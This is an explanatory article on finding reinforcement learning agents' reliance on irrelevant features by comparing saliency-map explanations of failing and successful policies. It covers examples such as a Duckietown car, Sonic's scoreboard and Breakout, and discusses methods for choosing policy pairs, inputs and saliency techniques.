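# Comparing failing and successful reinforcement learning policies to find reliance on irrelevant features

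## What it means to compare two policies' explanations

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, acting in an environment and adjusting itself to collect more reward. Agents sometimes learn to base their actions on things irrelevant to the task, and comparing the explanations of a failing agent and a successful one can reveal this. Suppose two simulated cars reach the same left-hand bend, with grass and a lake beyond it. One car turns, and a picture of the image regions that influence its steering highlights the white line at the edge of the road. The other gets stuck, and its picture highlights the lake and the grass. The stuck car comes from *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020), which used a driving simulator called Duckietown. The turning car is hypothetical, because the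 paper shows only the failing agent at that bend.

The lake may well have caused the car's failure, but the two pictures alone don't establish that. We need to define a few terms before we can say what would.

At each step the agent receives an observation, which may be a camera frame, a game screen or a short list of numbers. Its policy is the rule that turns the observation into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, so people can't read the rule directly. One run of the task is an episode, and the return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. Developers train the agent in one set of environments and then measure its return in others, called test environments. The stuck car had trained on a single map, and its return dropped markedly on several of the nine maps it had not trained on.

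A spurious feature is a part of the observation that correlated with good actions in training but doesn't affect which action is right. A policy relies on a feature if changing only that feature changes the policy's actions. Relying on a spurious feature is a problem, but relying on a relevant one is often good, as when a driving policy relies on lane markings. A spurious feature does no harm if the policy ignores it.

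A saliency map scores each region of the observation by how much it affects the policy's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) computes these scores by blurring one small patch of a video-game screen at a time and measuring how much the network's output changes. Shi and colleagues instead used a mask, which comes from a second network trained to hide as much of the image as it can while leaving the policy's action roughly unchanged. The part of the image that stays visible is the explanation.

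Papers often call the result the agent's "attention", which is slightly misleading because neither technique measures anything like looking. Blurring a region can also change the policy's output numbers without changing the action it chooses, so a bright region is a reason to suspect that the policy relies on it but doesn't demonstrate that it does.

### How a spurious feature gets into a policy

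Training rewards outcomes, so a policy that uses a cue does as well as one that uses the proper feature as long as the cue keeps coinciding with reward. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, found a clear case of this in the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earned reward for moving right through 47 training levels. Saliency maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. The timer runs and the clouds slide backward as the character advances, so each indicates how far the character has got through the level. Because the game unfolds the same way every time, that is a good guide to which button to press next.

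Song and colleagues then trained an agent on the scoreboard alone, with no view of the game, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. When they instead blacked out the scoreboard during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. This gain of about a tenth is real but modest, which suggests that the scoreboard was only part of the problem, since the clouds were still visible.

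Having few training scenes makes this worse. Song and colleagues showed why in a simplified version of the problem, where a linear controller received an observation in two parts. The first part carried the useful signal in the same form on every level, and the second carried it in a scrambled form that differed from level to level. On a single level, a controller that reads only the first part earns the optimal return, and so does one that splits its weight between the two parts in any proportion. For a one-step version of the task, they proved that gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights, does not remove the dependence on the scrambled part.

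In a deterministic environment, the correlation can arise more subtly, from the agent's own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. Their simplest example is a maze that shows a green or purple signal at the start and has a green and a purple goal at the far end. Once the agent has learned to take the upper route after green and the lower route after purple, it can infer the signal from its position and no longer needs to remember it. Relying on position does no harm until ice pushes the agent onto the other route, after which it can no longer pick the right goal.

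In their tests with PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from the current policy's recent experience, the return in the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent settled into its routes. DQN, which also learns from older stored experience, maintained its performance when it stored 100,000 steps but got worse when it stored 10,000. Replacing a fifth of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline, but random noise was not enough in another environment, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door.

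The failing policy in the maze uses less of its input than it should. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes policies that keep features they don't need from policies that keep only a limited set that happened to correlate with performance in training. Looking only for regions that are bright in the failing policy's map and dark in the successful one's would catch the lake but miss the forgotten signal, so the comparison must also look for regions that are dark in the failing policy's map and bright in the successful one's.

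In imitation learning, where the agent copies an expert's recorded actions instead of collecting reward, this problem is called causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a thought experiment about a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can closely match the recorded driving by braking only when the light is on, but it fails on the road because the light is an effect of braking. An identical network with the dashboard covered drives well. The paper reports the same pattern in experiments with the Atari game Pong, where a network that saw the previous action printed on the screen predicted the expert's held-out moves better but played worse than one that didn't.

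Seven years later, *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls this "a standing hazard of imitation learning" and notes that each known instance has needed either its own fix or the resource-intensive general remedy of consulting the expert during training. The strength of the correlation between cue and task also matters. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which trained language-model agents to choose tools, the shortcuts largely disappeared once that correlation fell below about 80%.

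### Why this action, and why this policy

Work on explaining agents uses "contrastive" for two different questions, which Miller (2018) distinguishes in *Contrastive Explanation*. "Why P rather than Q?" compares what happened with something that did not happen, while "Why P but Q?" compares it with something that did happen in another case.

Action contrast means asking why a car stayed put rather than turning left. It concerns one policy and one observation, and the turn is hypothetical. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) presents a typical tool for this, VisionMask, which draws a separate map for every action available to a single fixed policy, so that a user can see which parts of the image favour the chosen action over the others. Policy contrast means asking why this car got stuck when that one turned. Two policies receive the same observation, and both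 outcomes actually happened. The discussion from here on is about policy contrast.

Knowing why a policy favours one action over another does not settle why two policies act differently. The lake might well make the stuck car's policy favour staying put over turning. But the other car's policy could be just as sensitive to the lake and still turn, because it also responds to the edge line. Only the second policy's map can show this.

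Under the Difference Condition, a rule Miller takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, an answer must cite a cause of one outcome and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the other. Miller's example is a program that labels a photograph as a crow. A beak and feathers are good evidence for a crow, but they don't explain why the program chose crow over magpie, because magpies have them too. Similarly, if both cars steer by the yellow centre line, the line doesn't explain the difference between them, however bright it is in both maps.

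The choice of the successful policy, the reference policy, is therefore part of the question. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining agents' behaviour, states that "the foil determines which causes are explanatory", where the foil is the thing compared against. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Miller's survey of the social science of explanation, gives the example of Elizabeth opening a door. One may ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael, and each question has a different explanation. Similarly, comparing the stuck car with one that trained among many backgrounds may point to the lake, while comparing it with one that has a wider camera view may point to the edge of the frame. Miller's formal model also assumes that the explainer already knows the causal graph, which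 shows everything that influences the outcome and how those influences are connected. Nobody has such a graph for two neural networks, and a pair of saliency maps is only a rough substitute.

Other work compares policies by behaviour alone. *I Don't Think So* (2021) summarises two agents for a user through situations in which they disagree. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a distinction between differences of ability and differences of preference. In their driving example, one driver may merge behind another car while a second speeds up and merges in front, and both are competent. They attribute a disagreement to preference when both policies are confident in their choice and assign similar values to the situation they start from and to the situations they each reach some steps later. Two policies'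 maps can also differ only because the policies have different preferences, so the choice of which policies to compare matters a good deal.

### Three kinds of pair

Sometimes both policies score well, but one does so for the wrong reason. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder et al., 2025) gives an example from Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents trained with three algorithms, PPO, A2C and QR-DQN, all finished near 400 points. In the QR-DQN agents, about 60% of the saliency fell on the bricks, compared with about 20% in the other two. When Beylier and colleagues changed the colour of the bricks, the QR-DQN agents' reward fell towards zero, while the others' barely changed. Recolouring the score display and the wall above made no measurable difference to any of the agents.

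A pair like this can reveal a weakness before anything has gone wrong. Where both policies choose the same action, the difference between their maps cannot be a by-product of different choices. But the score doesn't show which policy is sound, so someone has to judge which features are relevant or run a test. In Breakout, the maps pointed to the bricks, which are relevant to the game, and it took the recolouring to show that what mattered to the policy was their colour, which is not.

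The stuck car is an example of a policy that fails only in new scenes. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe another in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They further trained a robot on one instruction filmed from one viewpoint and a second instruction filmed from another. When given the second instruction from the first viewpoint, the robot carried out the first instruction. Pairs that include such a policy are probably the best place to look for spurious features. The failing policy can already do the task in the old scenes, so something that changed between the old scenes and the new likely caused the failure.

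A reference policy that succeeds in the same environment where the other policy fails also shows that the task is possible there. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), whose method *ReCCoVER* detects causal confusion by altering an agent's environment, point out that an agent may fail simply because the alteration made the task impossible, for instance by moving the goal out of reach.

A policy that fails everywhere is the easiest to come by, because any half-finished training run supplies one. *STACHE* (2025) compares saved copies of one taxi-driving agent, and in a state where the finished policy drives south to its passenger, the half-trained one drives north. (The line between the kinds of pair is not sharp: the same half-trained policy already picks the passenger up correctly once it is in the right spot.)

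Comparing pairs of this kind reveals more about missing features than about spurious ones. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the predicted gaze of expert human players as a reference and asked whether agents fail because they miss what matters on the screen. Over training, the correlation between the agents' maps and human gaze rose from 0.17 to 0.32, and this similarity correlated strongly with game score (0.81 on average). A poor policy's map is therefore likely to differ from a good one's in many places, and most of that difference may reflect unfinished learning. The comparison can show that a policy ignores the ball, but when a policy does nothing well, a highlighted patch of background is much weaker evidence that relying on the background caused the failure.

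An investigator chooses a failing policy and a reference policy and runs both on the same set of inputs. The investigator then explains both policies' decisions with the same technique and measures how the explanations differ, taking into account how much explanations differ between policies trained identically except for the random seed. Before trusting the result, the investigator tries the technique on agents with a known flaw to see whether it finds that flaw. If only the failing policy seems to use a feature, or only the failing policy seems not to use it, the investigator changes that feature alone, in the image or in the environment, and checks whether the policy's actions and return change.

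## Choosing the two policies and the inputs to compare them on

Comparing a failing policy with a successful one relies on what John Stuart Mill called the method of difference. The method compares a case in which an effect occurs with one in which it doesn't. If the cases share every possible cause except one, and that one is present only where the effect occurs, then it is a cause of the effect. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton gives the example of two patients, Smith and Jones. Smith develops a brain disease called paresis and Jones doesn't. If the only plausibly relevant difference between their medical histories is that Smith had syphilis, we can infer that syphilis is a cause of paresis.

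Lipton's Difference Condition for contrastive explanations has the same structure. Under this rule, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones fell ill only if Jones didn't have syphilis.

Both rules need the two cases to be alike in other respects, but Lipton concedes that real cases seldom if ever differ in just one cause. Mill also admits in *A System of Logic* that he simplified by assuming that each effect has a single cause and does not mix with other effects. A stuck car may not fit that assumption, because its policy may respond to the lake, ignore the edge line, or do both.

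An investigator can keep the network design, reward, algorithm, training environments and amount of training as similar as possible for the two policies. Nearly every weight will still differ after training, but the fewer of these other factors differ, the fewer rival explanations there are for a difference between the maps.

Lipton adds that the second case is usually a substitute. Ideally, we would compare Smith with himself had he not fallen ill, but Jones is the closest case available. Similarly, we would ideally compare the stuck car's policy with the same policy without its sensitivity to the lake. The reference policy is a substitute for that, and some reference policies are much better substitutes than others.

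### Which pairs come closest

The best pair is two policies whose training differed in only one cue. De Haan and colleagues describe such a pair in a thought experiment, where one driving network is trained with the dashboard visible and the other with it covered. Song and colleagues trained Sonic agents with and without the scoreboard. If only the policy trained with the cue fails, the cue is the first thing to suspect.

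Training a twin requires another training run and a cue that someone already suspects, so twins are better for confirming a suspicion than for forming one. Twins also soon diverge, even if they start from the same weights, because each agent's actions determine which episodes it learns from. Some of the eventual difference between them will therefore have little to do with the cue.

Checkpoints, which are copies of one policy saved at different points in its training, are the next best option. They share their starting weights, network design and reward, and the later copy's history includes the earlier one's. In Lipton's example, a drought may explain why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, while a failure to store food may explain why India had one rather than other countries. Comparing checkpoints is like comparing India in different years, so it can show what changed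 during training but not what the policy lacked all along.

Training changes many things at once, so a difference between two checkpoints may be an ordinary effect of learning. Guo and colleagues found that untrained networks already respond to visually striking parts of the screen, and that reward then gradually shifts the maps towards objects that matter in the game. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the maps first highlighted the chicken and later also the spot at the bottom of the screen where it starts.

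The choice of reference checkpoint is also not obvious, because more training can make a policy worse outside its training scenes. The PPO agents in Suau and colleagues' icy maze got better and then worse. Lee (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Policy Comparison*, saved copies of an agent for Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million training actions. The copies with less training coped only slightly better with altered versions of the game. A pair in which an early checkpoint succeeds in new scenes and a later one fails is especially useful, because unfinished learning is then unlikely to explain the failure.

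Two runs that differ only in their random seed use the same training set-up but share no training history. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. If one policy fails and the other succeeds, nothing in the set-up explains why, so the investigator has to find the cause among differences that arose by chance. One could still argue for ranking such pairs above checkpoints, because both policies have finished training.

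Pairs of policies trained with different hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training, are worse. For example, the discount factor determines how much later rewards count. At 0.9999 an agent weighs distant rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones, while at 0.1 it gives little weight to any but the most immediate. Guo and colleagues trained PPO agents on six Atari games with discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9999 and computed all their maps on the same images.

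In Breakout, the maps highlighted mainly the ball at a discount factor of 0.9, both the ball and the number of lives left at the usual 0.99, and mainly the lives at 0.9999. (The paper's appendix calls this display the score instead; both are at the top of the screen.) Across the six games, the agents with a factor of 0.9999 also played poorly, even though their training had converged.

Suppose an investigator compares a failing 0.9999 agent with a successful 0.9 agent without knowing about the setting. A display at the edge of the screen is bright in the failing agent's map and dark in the other, just as it would be if the failing agent relied on a spurious feature. But the setting changed both how far ahead the agents plan and what their maps highlight, so comparing these two agents can't show which change made the failing one worse.

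The extra feature may even be relevant. In the submarine game Seaquest, maps for agents with a factor of 0.99 or more highlighted the oxygen bar, which the player eventually has to pay attention to. Maps for agents with a factor of 0.9 highlighted an approaching enemy, and these agents scored 15% more than those with the usual setting.

Pairs of policies trained with different algorithms are the last choice, because their networks may compute different kinds of things. PPO's policy network outputs preferences among actions, while DQN's network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Guo and colleagues note that networks that estimate future reward tend to respond to the game score, and they cropped the score out of the images when they compared algorithms.

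Lee found the same pattern in Amidar agents trained with a variant of DQN. Their maps often showed the score as more important than the enemies, which Lee called a clear sign of memorisation. Both readings are plausible and may both be right. Comparing with a PPO agent would not help much, since the score display could be dark in that agent's map simply because its output is different. A second DQN agent that handles the altered game well would be a better reference.

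### How much do identically trained policies differ?

Even the most closely matched policies will have somewhat different maps. A natural point of comparison is the seed baseline, which is how much maps differ between policies trained identically except for the seed. If the reference policy's map differs from the failing policy's no more than it differs from those of policies trained like the reference but with other seeds, the difference isn't evidence of anything.

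Guo and colleagues measured such a baseline before making their other comparisons. For each of six games, they trained five PPO agents with different seeds. They let a trained agent play, sampled 100 images evenly from the recording, and computed every agent's saliency map on each image. They then correlated the maps in each of the ten possible pairs of agents, which gave 6,000 correlations across the six games, with an average of 0.924. A correlation of 1 means that two maps are bright and dark in the same places to the same relative degree, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

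On this evidence, chance differences between training runs are small, and a failing policy whose map correlates with the reference's at 0.5 would stand out clearly. But the average may not hold in other cases, because the 6,000 correlations come from only 30 agents and cover games as different as Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents never learned to score.

High correlations may also come partly from empty space. Blurring a plain black area changes nothing, so every agent's map is dark there, which raises the correlation between whole maps. A scoreboard takes up so little of the screen that its brightness in the maps could vary a lot between seeds while the correlation stayed high. It therefore makes sense to compute the baseline for the suspected region as well as for the whole map, by measuring how bright the lake is in the maps of five successful siblings and how much that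 brightness varies.

The number of runs matters too. If the lake had nothing to do with failing, it would still be brighter in one failing policy's map than in the maps of five successful policies one time in six. With five failing and five successful runs, the chance that the lake would be brighter in every failing run's map than in any successful run's map is one in 252. These odds assume that the investigator chose the region in advance. An investigator who searches the whole image for any region that stands out will find one by chance much more often.

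Policies with similar maps can behave differently, and behaviour can vary a lot between repeated training runs. Gajcin and colleagues trained pairs of DQN policies for the merging task mentioned earlier. Both policies in each pair trained for 100,000 steps with the same reward, and both performed close to optimally. They still chose different actions roughly two to three times per episode, or between 1,843 and 2,910 times over 1,000 episodes, depending on the reward.

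Policies with real differences didn't always disagree more than equally trained ones. For one of the rewards, the two equally trained policies disagreed 2,910 times. One of them disagreed 2,691 times with a policy that had a tenth of the training and hadn't learned the task, and 1,490 times with a policy trained on a slightly different reward. A raw count of disagreements is therefore little help in telling which policy has a flaw.

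Gajcin and colleagues compared actions rather than maps, so their result doesn't contradict the 0.924 for the Atari maps. Their car's observation was also a list of ten numbers, and many small steering choices probably made no difference to the outcome. Still, their result suggests that seeds can agree much less in other settings, and that an investigator should measure the baseline again for each new task, algorithm and explanation technique. If the failing policy and the reference were trained with different recipes, each recipe needs its own set of seeds, because one may vary more than the other.

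### Whose episodes should supply the inputs?

Comparing both policies on the same inputs may still be unfair, because the inputs usually come from one policy's own episodes. The failing policy may reach frames that the reference policy never encounters. For example, if the stuck car has drifted onto the grass, the successful policy has probably never encountered a view of the road from there, and its map for that frame may mean little.

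Lee calls a state on-policy if a policy can reach it from a starting state through its own actions, and off-policy if only other actions would lead there. Some states can't be reached by any actions and can only be produced by editing the environment. The same frame can be on-policy for the failing policy and off-policy for the reference.

Lee trained an agent to cross a 25-by-16 grid with a wall in the middle. The agent learned the best route from its starting square, so its score looked perfect. Lee then looked at two squares off that route. The goal was still within reach from only one of them, and the learned policy failed from both. An explanation of the wall's effect would differ between this policy and the optimal one, although both do equally well from the starting square.

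Lee also tested Amidar agents in off-policy states, produced by letting people play first, letting other agents play first, or inserting 10 or 20 random actions. The agents consistently overestimated how much reward they would collect from these states, but their estimates were much more accurate on their usual path. Estimation errors were associated with low returns. If a policy neither acts well in a state nor predicts what will happen there, a map of its decision in that state is a poor guide to what a successful policy uses.

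Guo and colleagues saw something similar in the agents' maps when they used late-game frames from expert human play, beyond the best scores the agents had reached. In Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite, the maps became much less similar to predicted human gaze. In one frame from Montezuma's Revenge, the maps highlighted a familiar ladder instead of an enemy that was new to the agents. The similarity didn't fall in Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man, where late frames contain more of the same objects, moving faster. New objects therefore seem to be more of a problem than new arrangements of old ones, though Guo and colleagues say this needs more controlled tests.

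Sampling only from the reference policy's episodes keeps the inputs familiar to the reference but gives the failing policy unfamiliar ones. It may also leave out the failure, because a car that always takes the bend correctly never produces a frame from the place where the other gets stuck. Guo and colleagues took their main image set from a fully trained agent, so the half-trained checkpoints had to respond to frames they might seldom have reached on their own.

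To check whether this mattered, they repeated the analysis on frames from human play, using recorded eye movements instead of predicted ones. The overall pattern held, although in Frostbite one of their two measures of similarity to human gaze fell rather than rose with the score (correlation −0.46, not statistically significant).

A sensible default is to take frames from both policies' episodes and analyse the two sets separately, since pooling them would hide differences between them. If the lake is bright in the failing policy's maps on both sets, an unfamiliar view is unlikely to be the reason. If it is bright only on frames from the failing policy's own episodes, the policy may respond to the lake only after drifting off course, and the drift would then need a separate explanation.

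### Looking where the policies disagree

Two competent policies choose the same action on most frames of most episodes, so one option is to compare them only on disagreement states, where their actions differ. Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* describes how to find these states. One agent, the Leader, plays an episode while the program records what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do at every step. When their choices differ, the Disagreer takes over for a fixed number of steps. The program then restores the state from before the takeover, and the Leader continues. Because the Leader determines which states come up, the procedure runs a second time with the roles swapped.

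Some disagreements don't matter, as when two cars overtake a truck on different sides and end up in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by how much the two agents' final states differ in estimated value. They rescale each agent's value estimates to run from 0 to 1, add both agents' estimates for the state where the Leader ends up, do the same for the Disagreer, and take the difference. The score is high when both agents give one final state a high value and the other a low one.

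They tested whether clips selected this way help people tell agents apart. In the first experiment, 74 participants watched pairs of agents play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The three agents were an expert that averaged about 110,000 points, an agent with half the training that averaged 50,000, and one that was less able to perceive oncoming cars and averaged 55,000. Some participants saw the disagreement clips, and the others saw clips that an older method, HIGHLIGHTS, selected for each agent separately.

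The participants who saw disagreements were significantly better at picking the stronger agent in all three pairings. The least significant result was for the pairing of the two weaker agents (p = 0.018). Some participants who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips thought the expert was indecisive, apparently because a single clip showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs.

A second experiment, in which 45 participants had to identify the dominant traits of highway-driving agents, gave less clear results. Participants did significantly better with disagreement clips in one comparison (p = 0.014), but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

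These experiments show that disagreements are useful for finding a difference in skill, but not that they reveal its cause. For instance, nobody asked the participants what the weaker Frogger agent had failed to respond to. The ranking also depends on each agent's estimates of the value of states that the other agent reached, and Lee's results suggest that such estimates tend to be too high. To explain a failure, it is probably better to rank disagreements by the return that the agents actually collect afterward.

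When the two policies choose different actions on a frame, their maps may differ for that reason alone, so a set of frames where they choose the same action is a useful control.

The three conditions mentioned earlier are meant to pick out disagreements that reflect only preferences. Gajcin and colleagues collect disagreements with the same procedure and set a threshold for each condition. For confidence, they convert each policy's action values into shares that add up to 1, and the average of the two policies' largest shares must exceed 0.8. The policies' values for the state where they disagree, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, must differ by less than 0.1, and so must their values for the states they each reach ten steps later.

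Gajcin and colleagues got encouraging results when they used this filter to compare a cautious driving policy with four others whose rewards put increasing weight on making progress. At the lowest weight, the filter classed none of the 1,490 disagreements as a matter of preference, and that policy did merge behind the other car. The other three policies drove faster and merged in front. For them, the filter classed 182 of 2,779, 216 of 2,464 and 927 of 2,756 disagreements as matters of preference, in order of increasing weight. It found no preference-based disagreements between policies with the same training or between a trained policy and an undertrained one.

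Someone investigating a failure can use the filter in reverse, to set aside the disagreements that reflect only preferences. The remaining disagreements will still be of different kinds. The equally trained policies had around 2,000 disagreements that were not about preferences and, since both policies drove well, were probably not about ability either. Even between the cautious policy and the most aggressive one, two thirds of the disagreements did not pass the filter. The thresholds are also a matter of judgement, a limitation Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge.

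### Handing over control to locate the mistake

A policy may go wrong long before the failure becomes visible. The car that stops on the grass may have made its mistake several seconds earlier, when it steered too little at the start of the bend. Guo and colleagues studied failures using the frames just before an agent lost a life. This is simple, but by then it may be too late for the agent to avoid the danger.

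A more precise approach is to find the point after which the reference policy can no longer recover from the failing policy's mistakes. The investigator records an episode in which the policy fails, restores the simulator to successive steps, and lets the reference policy play on from each one. Suppose the car gets stuck at step 120. The reference policy finishes the lap in all ten attempts when it takes over at step 80, in nine from step 90, in two from step 95, and in none from step 100. The decisive mistake was then probably between steps 90 and 95, so the frames from those steps are the ones to explain.

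We can put this in terms of return. Let s<sub>t</sub> be the state at step t of the failing episode, r<sub>t</sub> the reward for the action taken there, γ the discount factor, and V<sub>ref</sub>(s) the average return that the reference policy collects from state s. If the reference policy takes over at step t, the expected return for the whole episode is

J(t) = r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + … + γ<sup>t−1</sup>r<sub>t−1</sub> + γ<sup>t</sup>V<sub>ref</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>).

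J(0) is what the reference policy would achieve from the start, and J at the end of the episode is what the failing policy actually achieved. One more step under the failing policy changes the total by

J(t+1) − J(t) = γ<sup>t</sup>[r<sub>t</sub> + γV<sub>ref</sub>(s<sub>t+1</sub>) − V<sub>ref</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>)].

These changes add up to the gap between J(0) and the failing policy's return, so each one is its step's contribution to that gap. A single large drop suggests one bad decision, while a long, gradual decline suggests a policy that is slightly wrong throughout, with no single moment to explain. In an environment with randomness, a drop may also be due to chance. Repeating the same action from the same state several times will show whether it usually leads to a drop.

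*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) is an earlier example of comparing two policies from a common state. It compares the outcomes expected under a learned policy with those expected under any other policy. In its small study of 82 participants, people preferred explanations of the agent's whole strategy to explanations of a single action.

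Lee gives the most complete mathematical treatment. An agent follows one policy until it first reaches a particular state, and from then on it either continues or switches to a second policy. Lee divides the expected return into the part collected before that state and the part collected after it. The first part is the same whether or not the agent switches, so it cancels out. The difference between the two versions of the second part is the state's impact:

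impact(s\*) = V<sub>after</sub>(continue) − V<sub>after</sub>(switch).

To calculate these values, Lee multiplies the reward for entering each state by how often the agent is expected to visit it, with later visits counting for less. Doing this separately for visits before and after s\* gives the two parts of the return.

An advantage of this measure is that it accounts for how likely the agent is to reach a state. Lee's example is a four-by-three grid with a goal and a lava pit, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. One policy is optimal, and the other takes the shortest path. The values of the two policies' chosen actions differed most at a square beside the lava, but the impact was largest at a different square, next to the start. The agent's discounted frequency of reaching this square is about 0.155, and the two policies' values there differ by 0.191. The product is roughly the impact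 Lee reports, 0.029.

In blackjack, Lee compared the optimal policy with the dealer's rule of drawing cards until the total is at least 17. The most important state was a player's total of 16 against a dealer's 5, where the dealer's rule is to draw another card and the optimal policy is to stop.

The measure needs some adaptation for diagnosing a failure. When the agent starts with the failing policy and switches to the successful one, switching at the start recovers the whole gap in return, so early states will tend to have the largest impact even if nothing has gone wrong yet. The mistake is located where the benefit of switching disappears, so the step-by-step changes in J(t) are more informative here. Lee's calculation also requires a finite number of states and full knowledge of how actions lead from one state to another. In an environment with camera images, an investigator has to estimate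 the same quantities from repeated simulator runs.

A failed rescue doesn't prove that recovery was impossible. The reference policy never drives onto the grass, so it may never have learned to reverse off it. Using several successful seeds instead of one reduces this problem, as does training the reference from more varied starts. In Lee's Amidar experiments, an agent that began each training episode with 50 random actions collected almost twice the return of the standard agent when continuing from a human player's position.

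The reference policy also needs the same history as the policy it replaces. Many Atari agents receive the last four frames, and some policies have a longer memory. In Suau and colleagues' maze, the coloured signal appears only at the start, so a reference policy that takes over halfway without having seen it can only guess which goal is right. The investigator should therefore feed the reference policy every observation up to the handover before it acts.

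Handing over control also helps with choosing inputs. If the reference policy can take over at a frame and still succeed, its map there is worth comparing with the failing policy's, even if the reference would never have reached that frame by itself. In the example of the stuck car, this favours frames from around step 90, when the failing policy is about to make its mistake and the reference can still avoid it. By step 100 the reference can't recover either, so the comparison would be between two policies that both fail.

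## Computing the two explanations and measuring how they differ

After choosing the frames, such as those from around step 90 of the stuck car's episode, the investigator computes a map for each policy on each frame. Several techniques produce these maps, and they measure different things, so a lake can be bright in one technique's map and dark in another's, even for the same policy.

### Gradients and blurred patches

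The simplest technique is gradient saliency. If a network computes an output f from pixels x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, the saliency of pixel i is

S<sub>i</sub> = |∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub>|.

A pixel's saliency is the gradient of the network's output with respect to that pixel, meaning how fast the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. The output might be the logit for steering left, which is the network's raw score for that action before it converts the scores into probabilities. One backward pass through the network gives the saliency of every pixel. Saliency maps are often noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the image, each with a little random noise added. Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies.

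Gradients only describe the effects of tiny changes. A policy may depend heavily on whether a lake is in view but respond no differently if the lake gets slightly brighter, in which case the gradient there is close to zero. Greydanus and colleagues also object that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something unlike any real frame.

Their own technique, perturbation saliency, makes a larger and more natural change. For each location (i, j), it produces the altered frame

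Φ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M,

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. M is a soft round spot centred on (i, j), with values close to 1 in the middle that fade to 0 further out. The altered frame is therefore blurred at that location and normal elsewhere. The saliency of the location is half the squared change in the logits:

S(i, j) = ½‖π<sub>u</sub>(I) − π<sub>u</sub>(Φ)‖².

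Here π<sub>u</sub> is the list of logits, and the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared changes over all actions. Greydanus and colleagues blur one location in every five-by-five block, so each map of an 80-by-80 image requires 256 altered frames. They compute a separate map from the squared change in the network's estimate of future reward.

Blurring a ball makes its position uncertain without adding anything new to the picture, whereas an older technique covers each patch with a grey square, which adds edges and a colour. But because a blur leaves areas of uniform colour unchanged, the map for a policy that responds to the lake's colour may be dark everywhere except at the shoreline. Greydanus and colleagues also blur only the latest frame, so the map can fail to show that a policy depends on information about the lake stored from earlier frames.

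### Effects on one action

Adding up the logit changes over all actions can be misleading. Suppose there are four actions and hiding a region lowers every logit by 1. The saliency is ½ × 4 = 2, but the action probabilities stay the same.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give an example from chess. The chess program Stockfish plays a bishop move that traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes every move worth much less, so earlier techniques mark it as important. Their alternative, SARFA, scores only the effects that are specific to the action under explanation. It first converts the values Q of the available actions into probabilities:

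P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp Q(s, b).

Let s be the original state, s′ the altered one and â the chosen action. The drop in that action's probability is

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

If removing the queen lowers all the values equally, Δp is zero. SARFA then checks whether the change also rearranged the other actions. It leaves out â, computes the probabilities of the remaining actions before and after the change, and measures the difference D between the two sets with the KL divergence, which has its own formula below. The final score is

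S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), where K = 1/(1 + D).

The score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is low if either is low. In the chess example, removing one of the black pawns improves a different bishop move without affecting the one that Stockfish played, so the pawn gets a low score.

Puri and colleagues gave 40 chess players 15 puzzles each. The players solved 72% of the puzzles with SARFA maps, 57% with no map and 41% with Greydanus-style maps. This is good evidence that SARFA highlights the pieces that matter in a position. But Stockfish is a very strong player, so the pieces that affect its choice of move are mostly the ones that matter in the position. With a failing policy, the features that affect its choices may differ from those that matter for the task, and the study provides little evidence of how well SARFA would work in that case.

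An investigator who uses SARFA to compare two policies should explain the same action, such as steering left, for both, even on frames where they choose different actions. The scores also depend on how confident each policy is. Suppose there are only two actions, and hiding the lake reduces the logit lead of steering left by 2. If the lead falls from 2 to 0, the probability of steering left drops by 0.38, but if it falls from 10 to 8, the probability drops by only 0.0003. A very confident policy can therefore have a dark saliency map even though the lake affects its logits as much as those of a less confident policy.

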